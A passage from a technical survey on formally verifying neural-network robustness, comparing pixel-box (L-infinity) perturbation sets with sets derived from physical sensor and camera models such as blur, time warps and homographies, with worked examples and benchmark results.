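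Bounding each input separately also simplifies the problem for exact solvers. In a linear program, a box over n inputs consists of 2n inequalities, each limiting a single variable, and most solvers handle such limits without adding rows. An L2 ball requires a quadratic constraint. The L1 norm requires an extra variable for each absolute value, as in Cheng and colleagues' encoding.

Their solver is a mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z and output y gets a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

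y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + (1 − b)M, y ≤ bM.

These constraints force y to equal z when b is 1 and to equal 0 when b is 0. The constant M must be at least as large as any value z can take, but an unnecessarily large M makes the solver's estimates loose. Cheng and colleagues used intervals to find a smaller M. This reduced the time on one digit-recognition problem from 478 to 187 seconds, but increased it on another from 517 to 764 seconds. Computing tighter bounds across several layers and choosing a better order for the cases brought these times down to 35 and 41 seconds.

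Boxes are also convenient to split, because cutting one interval in half produces two smaller boxes that together cover the original exactly. Take the toy network from the first section, whose margin is 5 − a − b with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). At radius 2, intervals alone gave a lower bound of −3 and proved nothing. Halving both inputs gives four boxes:

| x₁ | x₂ | Largest a | Largest b | Lowest margin from intervals |
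|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Every bound is now positive, so the property holds. This method, called branch and bound, splits the problem, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for every element of a 3,072-element image gives 2³⁰⁷², so for images verifiers usually split ReLUs instead.

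### Linear bound propagation

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bound propagation, which loses less information than intervals because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output then never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends,

u(z − l)/(u − l),

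and it never falls below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The program replaces each such ReLU with one of these lines and works backwards through the network until it has a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. It then finds the lowest value of that function over the box: the value at the centre minus ε times the L1 norm of the coefficients.

In the toy network at radius 2, x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. The upper lines give

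a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and b ≤ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2.

Adding the two cancels the inputs, so a + b is at most 4 and the margin is at least 1, which is the true minimum, found without splitting. In large networks the bound is rarely exact, because each replaced ReLU introduces some error and the errors build up over many layers.

The α and β in the verifier's name refer to two improvements. For a ReLU that needs the lower line, the program adjusts the line's slope, α, to get the best final bound. The program uses β for splits. If one case assumes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the program can subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from its lower-bounding function, for any β ≥ 0. This never raises the function within that case, so the bound stays valid, and the last step is still to minimise a linear function over a box. A good choice of β makes the bound tighter because it raises the function at points outside the case. *The 6th International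 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer technique, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the search that the program has already settled. It reports that the technique cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

Not all of this is specific to the box. Over an L2 ball, a linear function drops by at most ε times the L2 norm of its coefficients, which is just as easy to compute. The box has a clearer advantage in interval propagation and input splitting, and tools for it have had years of tuning. Mangal, Leino and colleagues wrote in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that no method for verifying already trained networks had achieved meaningful results for L2 changes on adversarially trained models as large as those in the competition. These are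 good reasons to start with a box, but they concern how easily a proof can be computed, not whether the set matches a sensor.

### Every pattern inside the box

The main logical argument for the box is that a property that holds for every input in a set also holds for every input in any subset. A proof at radius 8/255 therefore covers every error of up to 8 grey levels per element. The errors may be independent, form stripes along rows, or change every element by the same amount. They may recur in every frame or depend on the scene. Nobody has to measure a covariance matrix or choose a probability distribution, and the proof still applies if the noise changes as the camera warms up, as long as the errors stay inside the box.

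Mangal and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on accuracy. If a process, random or deliberate, changes each test input by any amount within the ball, the network's expected accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the original ones. The rule for changing inputs may differ from one input to the next. The bound holds because the network classifies every input counted towards certified accuracy correctly, and no change within the ball can alter its answer. The theorem also assumes that the correct label stays the same within each ball and that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. Certified accuracy is measured on a finite sample, which adds a small statistical error. With 10,000 randomly drawn test inputs, there is at most a 5% chance that the measured value exceeds the true one by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

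A successful proof over a box covers all noise inside it, but a counterexample does not necessarily mean that the network fails on real sensor noise. Suppose that in the toy network the two readings always err by equal and opposite amounts, so that x₂ = −x₁. Their sum is then always 0 and the margin is always 5, however large the errors are. A verifier that uses a box of radius 3 will still report the counterexample (3, 3), which this sensor cannot produce. When a verifier reports a counterexample, the user therefore still needs to check whether the sensor could produce that input. If it could not, the network might be safe even though the proof failed.

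### Sensors with known tolerances

The box fits best when a network takes a few separate sensor readings, each with a stated tolerance. Suppose a pressure sensor has a range of 0 to 10 bar and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.5% of full scale, and a thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C. If they read 4.2 bar and 80 °C, the true pressure is between 4.15 and 4.25 bar and the true temperature is between 79 and 81 °C. Each input has its own half-width, taken from the sensor's datasheet. The box also covers a constant offset in either sensor.

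The five inputs to ACAS Xu are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, all of which come from sensor measurements. A single radius for all five makes sense only after distances, angles and speeds have been scaled to a common range, so separate intervals are more natural. The errors may still be linked, since one faulty position estimate can affect both the distance and an angle, but with only five inputs a verifier can often handle the added combinations that never occur.

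Few benchmarks take their intervals from datasheets. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark on remaining useful life, a script picks test inputs at random and shifts a few readings by fixed percentages, and the description does not relate those percentages to any sensor's accuracy. Some of its properties concern expected behavior rather than noise, for example whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading changes, or stays within an expected range under given conditions. Most of the ACAS Xu properties likewise describe whole flight situations, such as an intruder that is far away and much slower. The input sets are boxes, but they represent operating conditions, not measurement error.

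A verifier can also be used without putting noise in a box. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a simulated car with 61 lidar beams. They added random noise to the readings, ran a verifier called Marabou 1,000 times for each noise setting, and counted how often the network could choose a dangerous action. In one scenario with Gaussian noise, it did so in 11% of cases. They left verifying whole input ranges to future work, so their result is an estimate from samples. Verifying a box would have given a yes-or-no answer covering every reading within a tolerance.

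### A minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues give perhaps the fullest defence of the ball. Their defence covers all Lp balls, including L1, L2 and L-infinity, and focuses mainly on attacks. They begin with the objection that the ball is both too weak and too strong as a description of an attacker. It is too weak because a real attacker need not keep changes small and could, for example, put a patch on a road sign. It is too strong because it gives the attacker control of every pixel at once.

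They answer that robustness within a small ball is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. If a change means nothing to a person but alters the network's answer, the network must be relying on something irrelevant to the task. An engineer would want to know this even if no attacker could exploit it.

The objection that the ball leaves out real errors and includes unrealistic ones also applies to noise. In the previous section's example, blur changed two pixels beside a sharp edge by 85 levels, far outside a ball of radius 8/255. The same ball contains checkerboard patterns in which neighbouring pixels err by 8 levels in opposite directions across the whole image. Such patterns are very unlikely in a camera whose neighbouring errors are positively correlated. Including them makes a proof harder to obtain but does not weaken a proof that succeeds, whereas even a successful proof does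 not cover the real errors that the ball leaves out.

Robustness to L-infinity perturbations is a convincing minimum requirement for handling sensor noise when the radius is very small. A network that changes its answer because of rounding has a fault that almost any application would expose. At larger radii, it is less clear that every network must meet this requirement, because a network may fail only on patterns that its sensor never produces. Such a failure can still point to a weakness in what the network has learned, but it does not show that sensor noise would cause an error.

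Mangal and colleagues also describe Lp robustness as the foundation for other kinds of robustness. The set of all rotated versions of a picture is not a ball around it, but the rotation angle can lie in an interval, so a verifier can work with a box over the angle. Because this box bounds the cause of the change instead of the pixels, the example supports methods built for boxes more than it supports a separate bound on every pixel. Mangal and colleagues also report that training for Lp robustness sometimes helps against other changes, an empirical question that a later section examines.

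A verifier needs an exact definition of its perturbation set, and Mangal and colleagues' last argument is that nobody can formally define all the images that mean the same thing to a person. One could train a second network to measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and the proof would then depend on an unreliable measure. This is a strong objection to defining the set by meaning. It has less force against noise, because lens blur, exposure error and read-noise distributions have formulas, even if their parameters are uncertain, so many precise alternatives to the pixel ball remain.

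Their paper offers little support for the current practice of only checking finished networks, which many competition benchmarks involve. They consider such work too narrow and think certification is useful mainly when developers train a network to be easy to certify.

### The default in 2026

Boxes have become common, as the latest competition shows. Ladner and colleagues include descriptions of 23 of the 24 benchmarks in its main track. The table groups them by the set over which the verifier must prove a property. The descriptions of four of the pixel benchmarks do not state the norm, so the grouping involves some judgement.

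| Input set | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes over pixels | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO, CORA, Challenging Certified Training, MetaRoom | 1,075 |
| Boxes over measured, state or latent variables | ACAS Xu, Collins remaining useful life, cersyve, ml4acopf, NN4Sys, cGAN, LinearizeNN, distribution shifts, safeNLP | 1,756 |
| Other or synthetic | LSNC-ReLU, TLL Verify Bench, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, Relusplitter | 392 |

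The second group is large mainly because of safeNLP, which contributes 1,080 problems about numerical representations of sentences. Latent variables are the inputs of a network that generates images. In cGAN, for instance, one number sets the distance to a car and four others control its surroundings, so a small box over five numbers produces varied pictures. The last group also contains some boxes, including a plain square in TLL Verify Bench, but these problems are artificial or reuse older benchmarks. LSNC-ReLU differs most clearly from a box because its problems involve ring-shaped regions around the stable state of a controlled aircraft.

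Benchmark designers often choose perturbations for their difficulty. ViT uses a radius of 1/255 and excludes images for which an attack succeeded or a simple method already gave a proof. ml4acopf, which concerns electricity networks, adjusts the   size of its perturbation according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample, and acknowledges that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. Traffic Signs uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 without relating them to a camera. MetaRoom is an exception because it derives its pixel intervals from small simulated camera movements. Choosing problems by difficulty is reasonable in a contest between programs, but the resulting radii are not evidence about sensor noise.

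The tools have developed alongside these problems. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2026, scoring 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track in 2026. Vibecheck, a new program written in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second that year with 2,278.6 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Researchers who can express their question as a box can use these programs immediately, while those who propose a different set may first have to build a tool for it.

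The file format has also favoured boxes. Verifiers read their problems in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the older version of the language with a query that gives each input a lower and an upper bound on its own line. A query describes a counterexample, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies all the lines. For the toy network at radius 1, with the margin as output Y0, the query would state that X0 and X1 each lie between −1 and 1 and that Y0 is at most 0.

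Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, and had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted different dialects. Benchmark designers sometimes had to work around these limits. For example, the LinearizeNN team added connections that copied the inputs to the output because their property compared the two. Version 2.0 supports several networks and inputs, gives access to hidden layers, lets users specify a network's number type, and defines exactly what each query means.

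The new grammar can also describe errors that vary together. For example, two inequalities can require X0 and X1 to differ by at most 0.1, and products of variables can define curved sets. Sources disagree on how much of this was new. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the features that version 1.0 lacked, while Roy and colleagues state that both versions offer the same arithmetic operations. The lack of a formal grammar in version 1.0 may explain the disagreement, since a construct could appear in the language without every tool accepting it. Every main-track benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, so tools could fall back on the old one when they could not handle a construct in the new one. The format no longer prevents the use of other input sets, although a tool that can read a constraint may still be slow to process it.

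Papers continue to cite sensor noise as a reason for local robustness and then adopt the L-infinity ball by convention. For example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* justifies its choice of the L-infinity norm by citing earlier research and existing verifiers. One of its tasks is to detect frost in images of Mars, with perturbation radii from 0.0003 to 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest radius is about 0.23 of an 8-bit grey level, less than half the maximum rounding error.

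## The case for deriving the set from the sensor and the scene

Camera shake during an exposure can change every pixel of a photograph, but all the changes follow from a few quantities, such as the direction and length of the movement. Some researchers therefore define the perturbation set by its physical cause. They write the disturbed input as a function of these parameters, give each one a range, and use a verifier to check whether the property holds for all values in those ranges.

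Let x₀ be the undisturbed input, z the parameters and Z their range. The perturbation set is

C = {g(x₀, z) : z in Z},

where g is the formula for the disturbance. For an exposure error, z is a single number, the relative error, and g(x₀, z) = (1 + z)x₀ in linear levels. If the exposure can be off by 10% either way, Z is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Such a set can contain large pixel changes, like those that blur causes at a sharp edge, and still leave out the checkerboard patterns that every pixel box includes.

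### The perturbation layer

Most verifiers accept only intervals on a network's inputs, so they cannot use C directly. The usual solution is to place extra layers that compute g, together called a perturbation layer, before the network f and verify the combined network f(g(x₀, z)). Its only input is z, because the photograph's pixel values are constants inside the perturbation layer. For the exposure error, this layer has a single input and one output for each pixel, and each pixel's value serves as both a weight and a bias.

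The verifier still receives a box, but the box now covers parameters and is often a single interval. This makes input splitting practical even for images, because cutting one interval into 1,000 short pieces gives only 1,000 easy problems.

### Blurring three pixels

Take a row of three pixels, (0, 1, 0), which shows one white dot on a black background. Blur it with the kernel (z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3), where z runs from 0 to 1. A kernel is a list of weights: each new pixel is a weighted sum of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, and pixels beyond the edge count as 0. The blurred image is

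(z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3).

At z = 0 the image is unchanged, and at z = 1 all three pixels equal 1/3. The total brightness is always 1, because the blur only moves light between pixels. The perturbation layer for this image has weights (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and biases (0, 1, 0).

The smallest box that contains all these images lets the outer pixels range from 0 to 1/3 and the middle one from 1/3 to 1. Inside the box, the total can be as low as 1/3, at (0, 1/3, 0), or as high as 5/3, at (1/3, 1, 1/3). Suppose a network adds up the pixels and reports a dot when the total is between 0.8 and 1.2. This network correctly classifies every blurred image, but a verifier that uses the box will return (0, 1/3, 0) as a counterexample, even though no value of z produces that image.

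Interval propagation gains nothing from an added perturbation layer, because it computes a separate range for each of the layer's outputs. This discards the pixels' shared dependence on z and gives exactly the box again. Linear bound propagation keeps each pixel as an expression in z, so when the network adds the three expressions, z cancels and the total is exactly 1. Splitting the range of z also works, since on a piece of width w, intervals place the total between 1 − 2w/3 and 1 + 2w/3. Four pieces of width 1/4 give a range from 0.83 to 1.17, which proves the property with intervals alone.

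### Camera shake, box blur and sharpening

In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2024) apply this idea to image classifiers. They trace the perturbation layer to work from 2018 onwards on changes such as brightness and contrast, and contribute a simple way to build one for filters that mix neighbouring pixels.

A 3-by-3 box blur filter gives all nine pixels the weight 1/9. A filter for camera shake at 45 degrees gives 1/3 to each of the three pixels along a diagonal. A sharpening filter gives the central pixel a weight of 2 and each of its four direct neighbours −1/4. The weights in all three filters sum to 1, which preserves the overall brightness.

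The parameter z mixes the chosen kernel P with the identity kernel B, which leaves an image unchanged:

K(z) = (1 − z)B + zP.

For diagonal shake, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the other two are z/3, as in the three-pixel example. One can think of z as the share of the exposure during which the camera was moving. A movement half as long would need a smaller kernel, not a z of 0.5.

Filtering is a linear operation, so the filtered image is also linear in z. Writing I for the image, ∗ for filtering and A for P − B,

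I ∗ K(z) = I ∗ B + z(I ∗ A).

The program filters the image once with A and once with B, and uses the results as the weights and biases of a single linear layer. A kernel with m parameters would require filtering the image m + 1 times. The layer reproduces the formula exactly, so any counterexample is an image that the formula can produce. An engineer can look at that image and judge whether the failure matters.

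Brückner and Lomuscio tested kernels from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels at five strengths, where strength is the largest allowed value of z. They ran the Venus verifier with input splitting and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Their largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The table shows the number of these images for which Venus proved the network robust.

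| Kernel size | Strength | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake 0° | Shake 45° | Shake 90° | Shake 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

None of these problems timed out, so Venus found a counterexample for every image it did not prove robust. That is unusual for a network of this size, and it means the table measures the network's robustness rather than the verifier's limits. Kernel size and strength affected the results much more than network size did. Sharpening did little damage, which Brückner and Lomuscio attribute to it strengthening edges, whereas blur destroys information.

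They compared their method with the one that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) describe in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*. The older method sets each pixel's interval to run from the lowest to the highest value in the patch around it. A successful proof covers every kernel of the given size whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the three-pixel image, every patch contains both black and white, so each interval runs from 0 to 1 and the box includes an all-black and an all-white image. No such kernel can produce either image, because it turns the single white dot into a copy of its own three weights, which sum to 1. The images that the kernels can produce form a flat triangle inside the cube that the verifier has to check.

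On Brückner and Lomuscio's four benchmarks, the older method did not prove robustness for any problem. With 3-by-3 kernels, Venus found counterexamples for 196 of 197 problems and timed out on the other. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the older method also covers kernels that shift the whole picture by one pixel, and a network could fail on those while handling blur well. The new method checks a narrower property and needs a separate run for each kernel.

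### Filters and time warps

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* extends the approach from images to speech and heart recordings with a tool called VeriS. Position-invariant disturbances, one of the two classes the paper defines, apply the same filter everywhere, as blur does in an image or an echo does in a recording. VeriS encodes each one as a single linear layer, as Brückner and Lomuscio do.

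In a position-varying disturbance, the weights differ from place to place. The example is a time warp, in which a recording runs slightly fast in some places and slightly slow in others. The new reading at position i is the old reading at position i + zcᵢ, where cᵢ is the full shift at that point. The shifted position usually falls between two readings, so the formula interpolates between them. The old reading at position j gets the weight

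max(0, 1 − |i + zcᵢ − j|).

Suppose the readings are 10, 20, 40 and 30, and the full shift at the second position is 1.5. The second reading rises from 20 to 40 as z grows from 0 to 2/3, then falls to 35 at z = 1, so a single linear layer cannot describe its path.

VeriS therefore builds the formula out of ReLUs. The absolute value of k equals ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), and the outer maximum is another ReLU, so each weight needs three ReLUs. Each pair of positions has its own weight, so a speech recording with 4,000 readings needs 16 million weights and 48 million ReLUs, compared with about 41,000 neurons in total when the disturbance is a simple filter. Without rewriting the absolute values and merging neighbouring linear steps, VeriS solved none of the 1,944 time-warp problems.

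With them, VeriS and existing verifiers solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%) within time limits of 30 seconds for each filter problem and 60 seconds for each time warp. That count includes problems that ended in a counterexample; only 3,529 problems, or 64% of the total, ended in a proof.

| Disturbance | Largest z | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.1 | 1,131 | 22 | 35 |
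| Filter | 0.5 | 876 | 225 | 87 |
| Filter | 1.0 | 575 | 513 | 100 |
| Time warp | 0.1 | 521 | 0 | 127 |
| Time warp | 0.2 | 283 | 0 | 365 |
| Time warp | 0.3 | 143 | 0 | 505 |

Raising the filter strength mostly turned proofs into counterexamples, so the networks do become less robust under stronger filters. Raising the time-warp strength turned proofs into undecided cases instead. The paper takes the lack of counterexamples as a sign that the warps preserve the signal, which is plausible but unconfirmed because 997 problems were undecided.

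The results also depended on how the verifier split the problem. On low-pass filters, which remove fast changes from a signal, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems when it split the input z and 39% when it split ReLUs.

The VeriS developers also tried the box approach on the same 3,564 filter problems, using intervals that cover all the values each input element could take. The box gave no proofs, 3,546 counterexamples and 18 undecided cases, whereas the perturbation layer gave 2,582 proofs. Where the layer gave a proof, any counterexample from the box must be an input that the filter cannot produce, so at least 2,564 of the box's counterexamples were false alarms. The developers acknowledge that tighter intervals may exist, so a better box might have done somewhat better.

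With one parameter, an engineer could also run the network at a thousand values of z, which would probably find most of the real counterexamples. The proof adds certainty about the values in between. It becomes more valuable as the number of parameters grows, since a grid with a thousand values for each of six parameters has 10¹⁸ points.

### Camera motion

Camera motion, unlike blur, moves the scene across the image. Each pixel's new value is interpolated from the four pixels around the point in the original image that now lands on it. As the camera turns, that point moves across the original image, and the pixel's value can change in complicated ways. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) shows a pixel in an image of a traffic sign that goes from black to white to grey during a 10-degree turn.

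Early verifiers gave each pixel an interval wide enough for all its values, which again produces a loose box. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel with one straight line from above and one from below. Both lines are functions of the camera or image parameters, so the bounds on different pixels stay linked through those parameters. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use several lines on each side, taking the lowest of the upper lines as the upper bound and the highest of the lower lines as the lower bound.

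For example, suppose a pixel's brightness rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 5 degrees of a rotation and falls back to 0 over the next 5. With one line on each side, the best bounds are the constants 0 and 1, the same as interval bounds. With two upper lines, one rising and one falling, the upper bound follows the curve exactly, and the area between the bounds is halved. The lower bound stays at 0 even with more lines, because the maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards and so cannot follow a peak.

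Batten and colleagues find the lines in two steps, following DeepG. They first compute the pixel's value at many sample angles and fit lines that stay on the right side of the curve at those samples. The curve might still cross a line between samples, so they then correct for this using a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the line touches the curve at two samples h degrees apart, the curve can overshoot it by at most Lh/2 between them. With L = 0.2 per degree and samples 0.1 degrees apart, that is 0.01, so shifting the line by 0.01 makes the bound sound. Where the possible overshoot is too large, the program adds more samples. If the value used for L is too small, the bound may be wrong, and the verifier's output will not show the error.

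The extra lines helped most on a small convolutional network. For a 10-degree rotation of 50 handwritten digits, Venus proved 20% robust with single lines and 48% with piecewise ones, and the undecided share fell from 78% to 52%. On a six-layer network without convolutions, the extra lines mostly led to more counterexamples. When the digits could grow by a factor of up to 1.3, Venus proved no image robust with either method, but the share it refuted rose from 24% to 78%.

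A counterexample means less here than it did for blur, because the bounds only approximate the set of real transformed images. On a two-layer network with a small shear, the method using single lines proved 20% of the images and refuted the other 80%, while the second method proved 26% and refuted 74%. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three of the counterexamples found with single lines were images that no shear in the range could produce.

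Batten and colleagues also compared their results with DeepG's published results. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into ten smaller problems, DeepG certified 87.8% of the digits and the new method certified 92.9%. More than half of that gain came from using a stronger verifier, Venus, which certified 90.8% with single lines.

### Homographies

Rotating a picture in its own plane imitates a camera that rolls about its viewing direction. Most other camera movements also change the perspective. If the scene is flat, as a road sign or runway nearly is, a transformation called a homography relates any two views exactly. It uses a 3-by-3 matrix H to send the point (u₀, v₀) in one image to the point (u, v) in the other, with

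u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

and v is the same fraction with the second row of H on top. The denominator accounts for depth: parts of the surface that are farther away look smaller. In a plain rotation or shear of the picture, the denominator is always 1.

The matrix follows from the camera's movement:

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, d is the distance to the surface, and K is a matrix that holds the focal length and image centre. Because t appears only divided by d, moving the camera changes the image less when the surface is farther away.

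Consider a turn to the side by an angle ψ, with the focal length f measured in pixels. A pixel s columns from the image centre takes its value from the column at

f(f sin ψ + s cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − s sin ψ)

from the centre of the original. With f = 100 and a 5-degree turn, the central pixel takes its value from 8.7 columns away. The pixel at s = 50 takes its value from column 61.4, which is 11.4 columns away. The turn therefore stretches the picture as well as shifting it.

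Durand and colleagues worked out how fast these positions can change for each type of movement, which gives the Lipschitz constants the correction needs. The formula is undefined where the denominator is 0, which in their examples happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more. When looking for the steepest change, they also included angles that the earlier method had left out, and they corrected a half-pixel offset. Their program computed the bounds up to 89% faster than the earlier one and made them up to 7% tighter.

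They then adapted Venus to accept these bounds and tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images certified for each camera movement. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Movement | Range | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilt up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
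| Yaw (turn to the side) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Timeouts, number | all | 0 | 2 | 178 |

Roll and sideways movement gave the best results. Under the paper's assumptions, they simply rotate and shear the picture, and developers often include such changes in training data. Widening the yaw range on the digits reduced the certified share from 76% at 1 degree to 41% at 4 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees.

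The zeros for traffic signs do not mean that every sign has a view that fools the network. If each of the six movements was run on all 100 images, 178 of the 600 problems timed out. The rest may include counterexamples that lie within the bounds but match no real camera position. A sign that the network misclassifies before any movement also cannot count as certified. The zeros are still a poor result for networks meant for driving, but they do not show how often a real movement would cause an error.

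Computing the bounds can take longer than the verification that uses them. For CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 31 minutes on average, while verification took 41 seconds. For the traffic signs, the bounds took about 5 minutes and verification took 89 minutes.

Geometry also cannot determine what was outside the original picture. When a camera turns, new scenery enters at one edge, and Durand and colleagues have to fill that strip, normally with black. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels instead.

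As a practical case, they examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of test images for camera translations of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. This doesn't show that the classifier fails on the other images. Still, 16% is surprisingly low, because if the runway is 500 metres away and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts the runway by only 0.2 pixels. Either the classifier's margin is very thin on many images, or the bounds are too loose even for such tiny changes. Running the classifier on images from many sampled positions would help show which.

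The runway classifier was not trained for robustness, and Durand and colleagues suggest doing so. Certified training does this by computing an upper bound on the network's worst error over the perturbation set and adjusting the weights to reduce that bound. Nearly all the results in this section concern networks that were not trained this way for the disturbance in question. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) addresses this for blur, citing the risk that camera shake poses to vision systems in critical uses. A one-parameter set should suit certified training well, because the bounds have far less room to become loose than they do over thousands of independent pixels.

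### Limits on several pixels at once

An engineer who has no formula for a disturbance may still know something about how the pixels change together, and can then keep the pixel box and add constraints that link the pixels. In the three-pixel example, suppose the engineer knows only the box and that the total brightness stays 1. The brightness constraint removes (0, 1/3, 0) and is enough to prove that the dot detector works. The remaining set is still larger than the set of blurred images, because it contains images such as (1/3, 2/3, 0), while the blur always gives the two outer pixels the same value. The box has three free parameters, the constrained set has two, and the blur formula has one.

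A verifier can include such a constraint with little extra work. Suppose it must find the lowest value of the score p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the pixel values. Over the box alone, the lowest value is 2/3. The constraint makes the pixel values sum to 1, so the verifier can subtract any multiple of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 1 without changing the score. Subtracting this expression once leaves 1 + p₂, which is at least 4/3. For a score with several inputs and one constraint, the verifier must find the multiple that gives the best bound.

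*Fit-LRP* (2026) describes how current tools handle extra linear constraints. Clip-and-Verify, the recent addition to α,β-CROWN, gives an exact solution for one extra constraint. It handles several constraints one at a time, which is faster on large problems but gives a looser result. In its developers' experiments, it still reduced the number of subproblems α,β-CROWN had to examine by up to 96%. Fit-LRP computes the final bound exactly under several constraints and also works on non-convex regions, which have dents or gaps.

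Constraints like these could exclude unrealistic noise. Suppose each pixel may be wrong by up to 8 levels, but the errors of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 2. The largest error in a network layer that subtracts one pixel from the next would then fall from 16 levels to 2, and the constraint would exclude the checkerboard patterns. The number 2 is hard to justify, because positive correlation between neighbouring pixels makes large differences rare but not impossible, so someone has to choose the cut-off.

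### One formula for each disturbance

The main objection to physical formulas is that each one covers only the disturbance it describes. A proof against camera shake at 90 degrees does not cover shake at 135 degrees. With 9-by-9 kernels at full strength, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 36 of 45 MNIST problems at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees. Durand and colleagues vary one camera movement at a time, but a real camera can turn, tilt and shift at once. By contrast, a pixel box covers every disturbance that stays within its radius, including ones nobody anticipated.

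The box has this advantage only for small disturbances. A box with a radius of 8 levels does not cover blur at a sharp edge, whether or not anyone anticipated the blur. A network that processes images from a moving vehicle will encounter both small errors of unknown form and large errors of known form, so it makes sense to verify it against both.

One proof can also cover both blur and pixel noise. Let the disturbed image be g(x₀, z) + e, where z describes the blur and e adds a separate small error to each pixel. If each error in the three-pixel example is at most 0.02 in either direction, the total lies between 0.94 and 1.06, and the dot detector still passes. The verifier now has four input intervals, one for z and three for the errors. VeriDou, a tool discussed in a later section, verifies such combinations.

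Combining several formulas can be harder. If an exposure error b follows a blur of strength z, the result contains the product bz, so a single linear layer can no longer describe it and the verifier has to bound the product. A blur kernel for straight camera motion also doesn't cover shake along a curved path. Adding parameters covers such cases, but the approach's main advantage is that the verifier has few dimensions to search, and each added parameter reduces that advantage.

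A formula can also be inexact for the disturbance it is meant to model. Real blur mixes light before the camera encodes it, while these benchmarks blur the stored pixel values. If a pixel at the border between black and white receives half of the full light, its level should be about 186 after the gamma encoding described earlier. Averaging the stored levels 0 and 255 gives 128, which is 58 levels too dark. The perturbation layer could correct this by decoding the image, blurring it and encoding it again, but the verifier would then have one more curve to bound, and the proof would depend on knowledge of the camera's processing, which manufacturers do not always publish.

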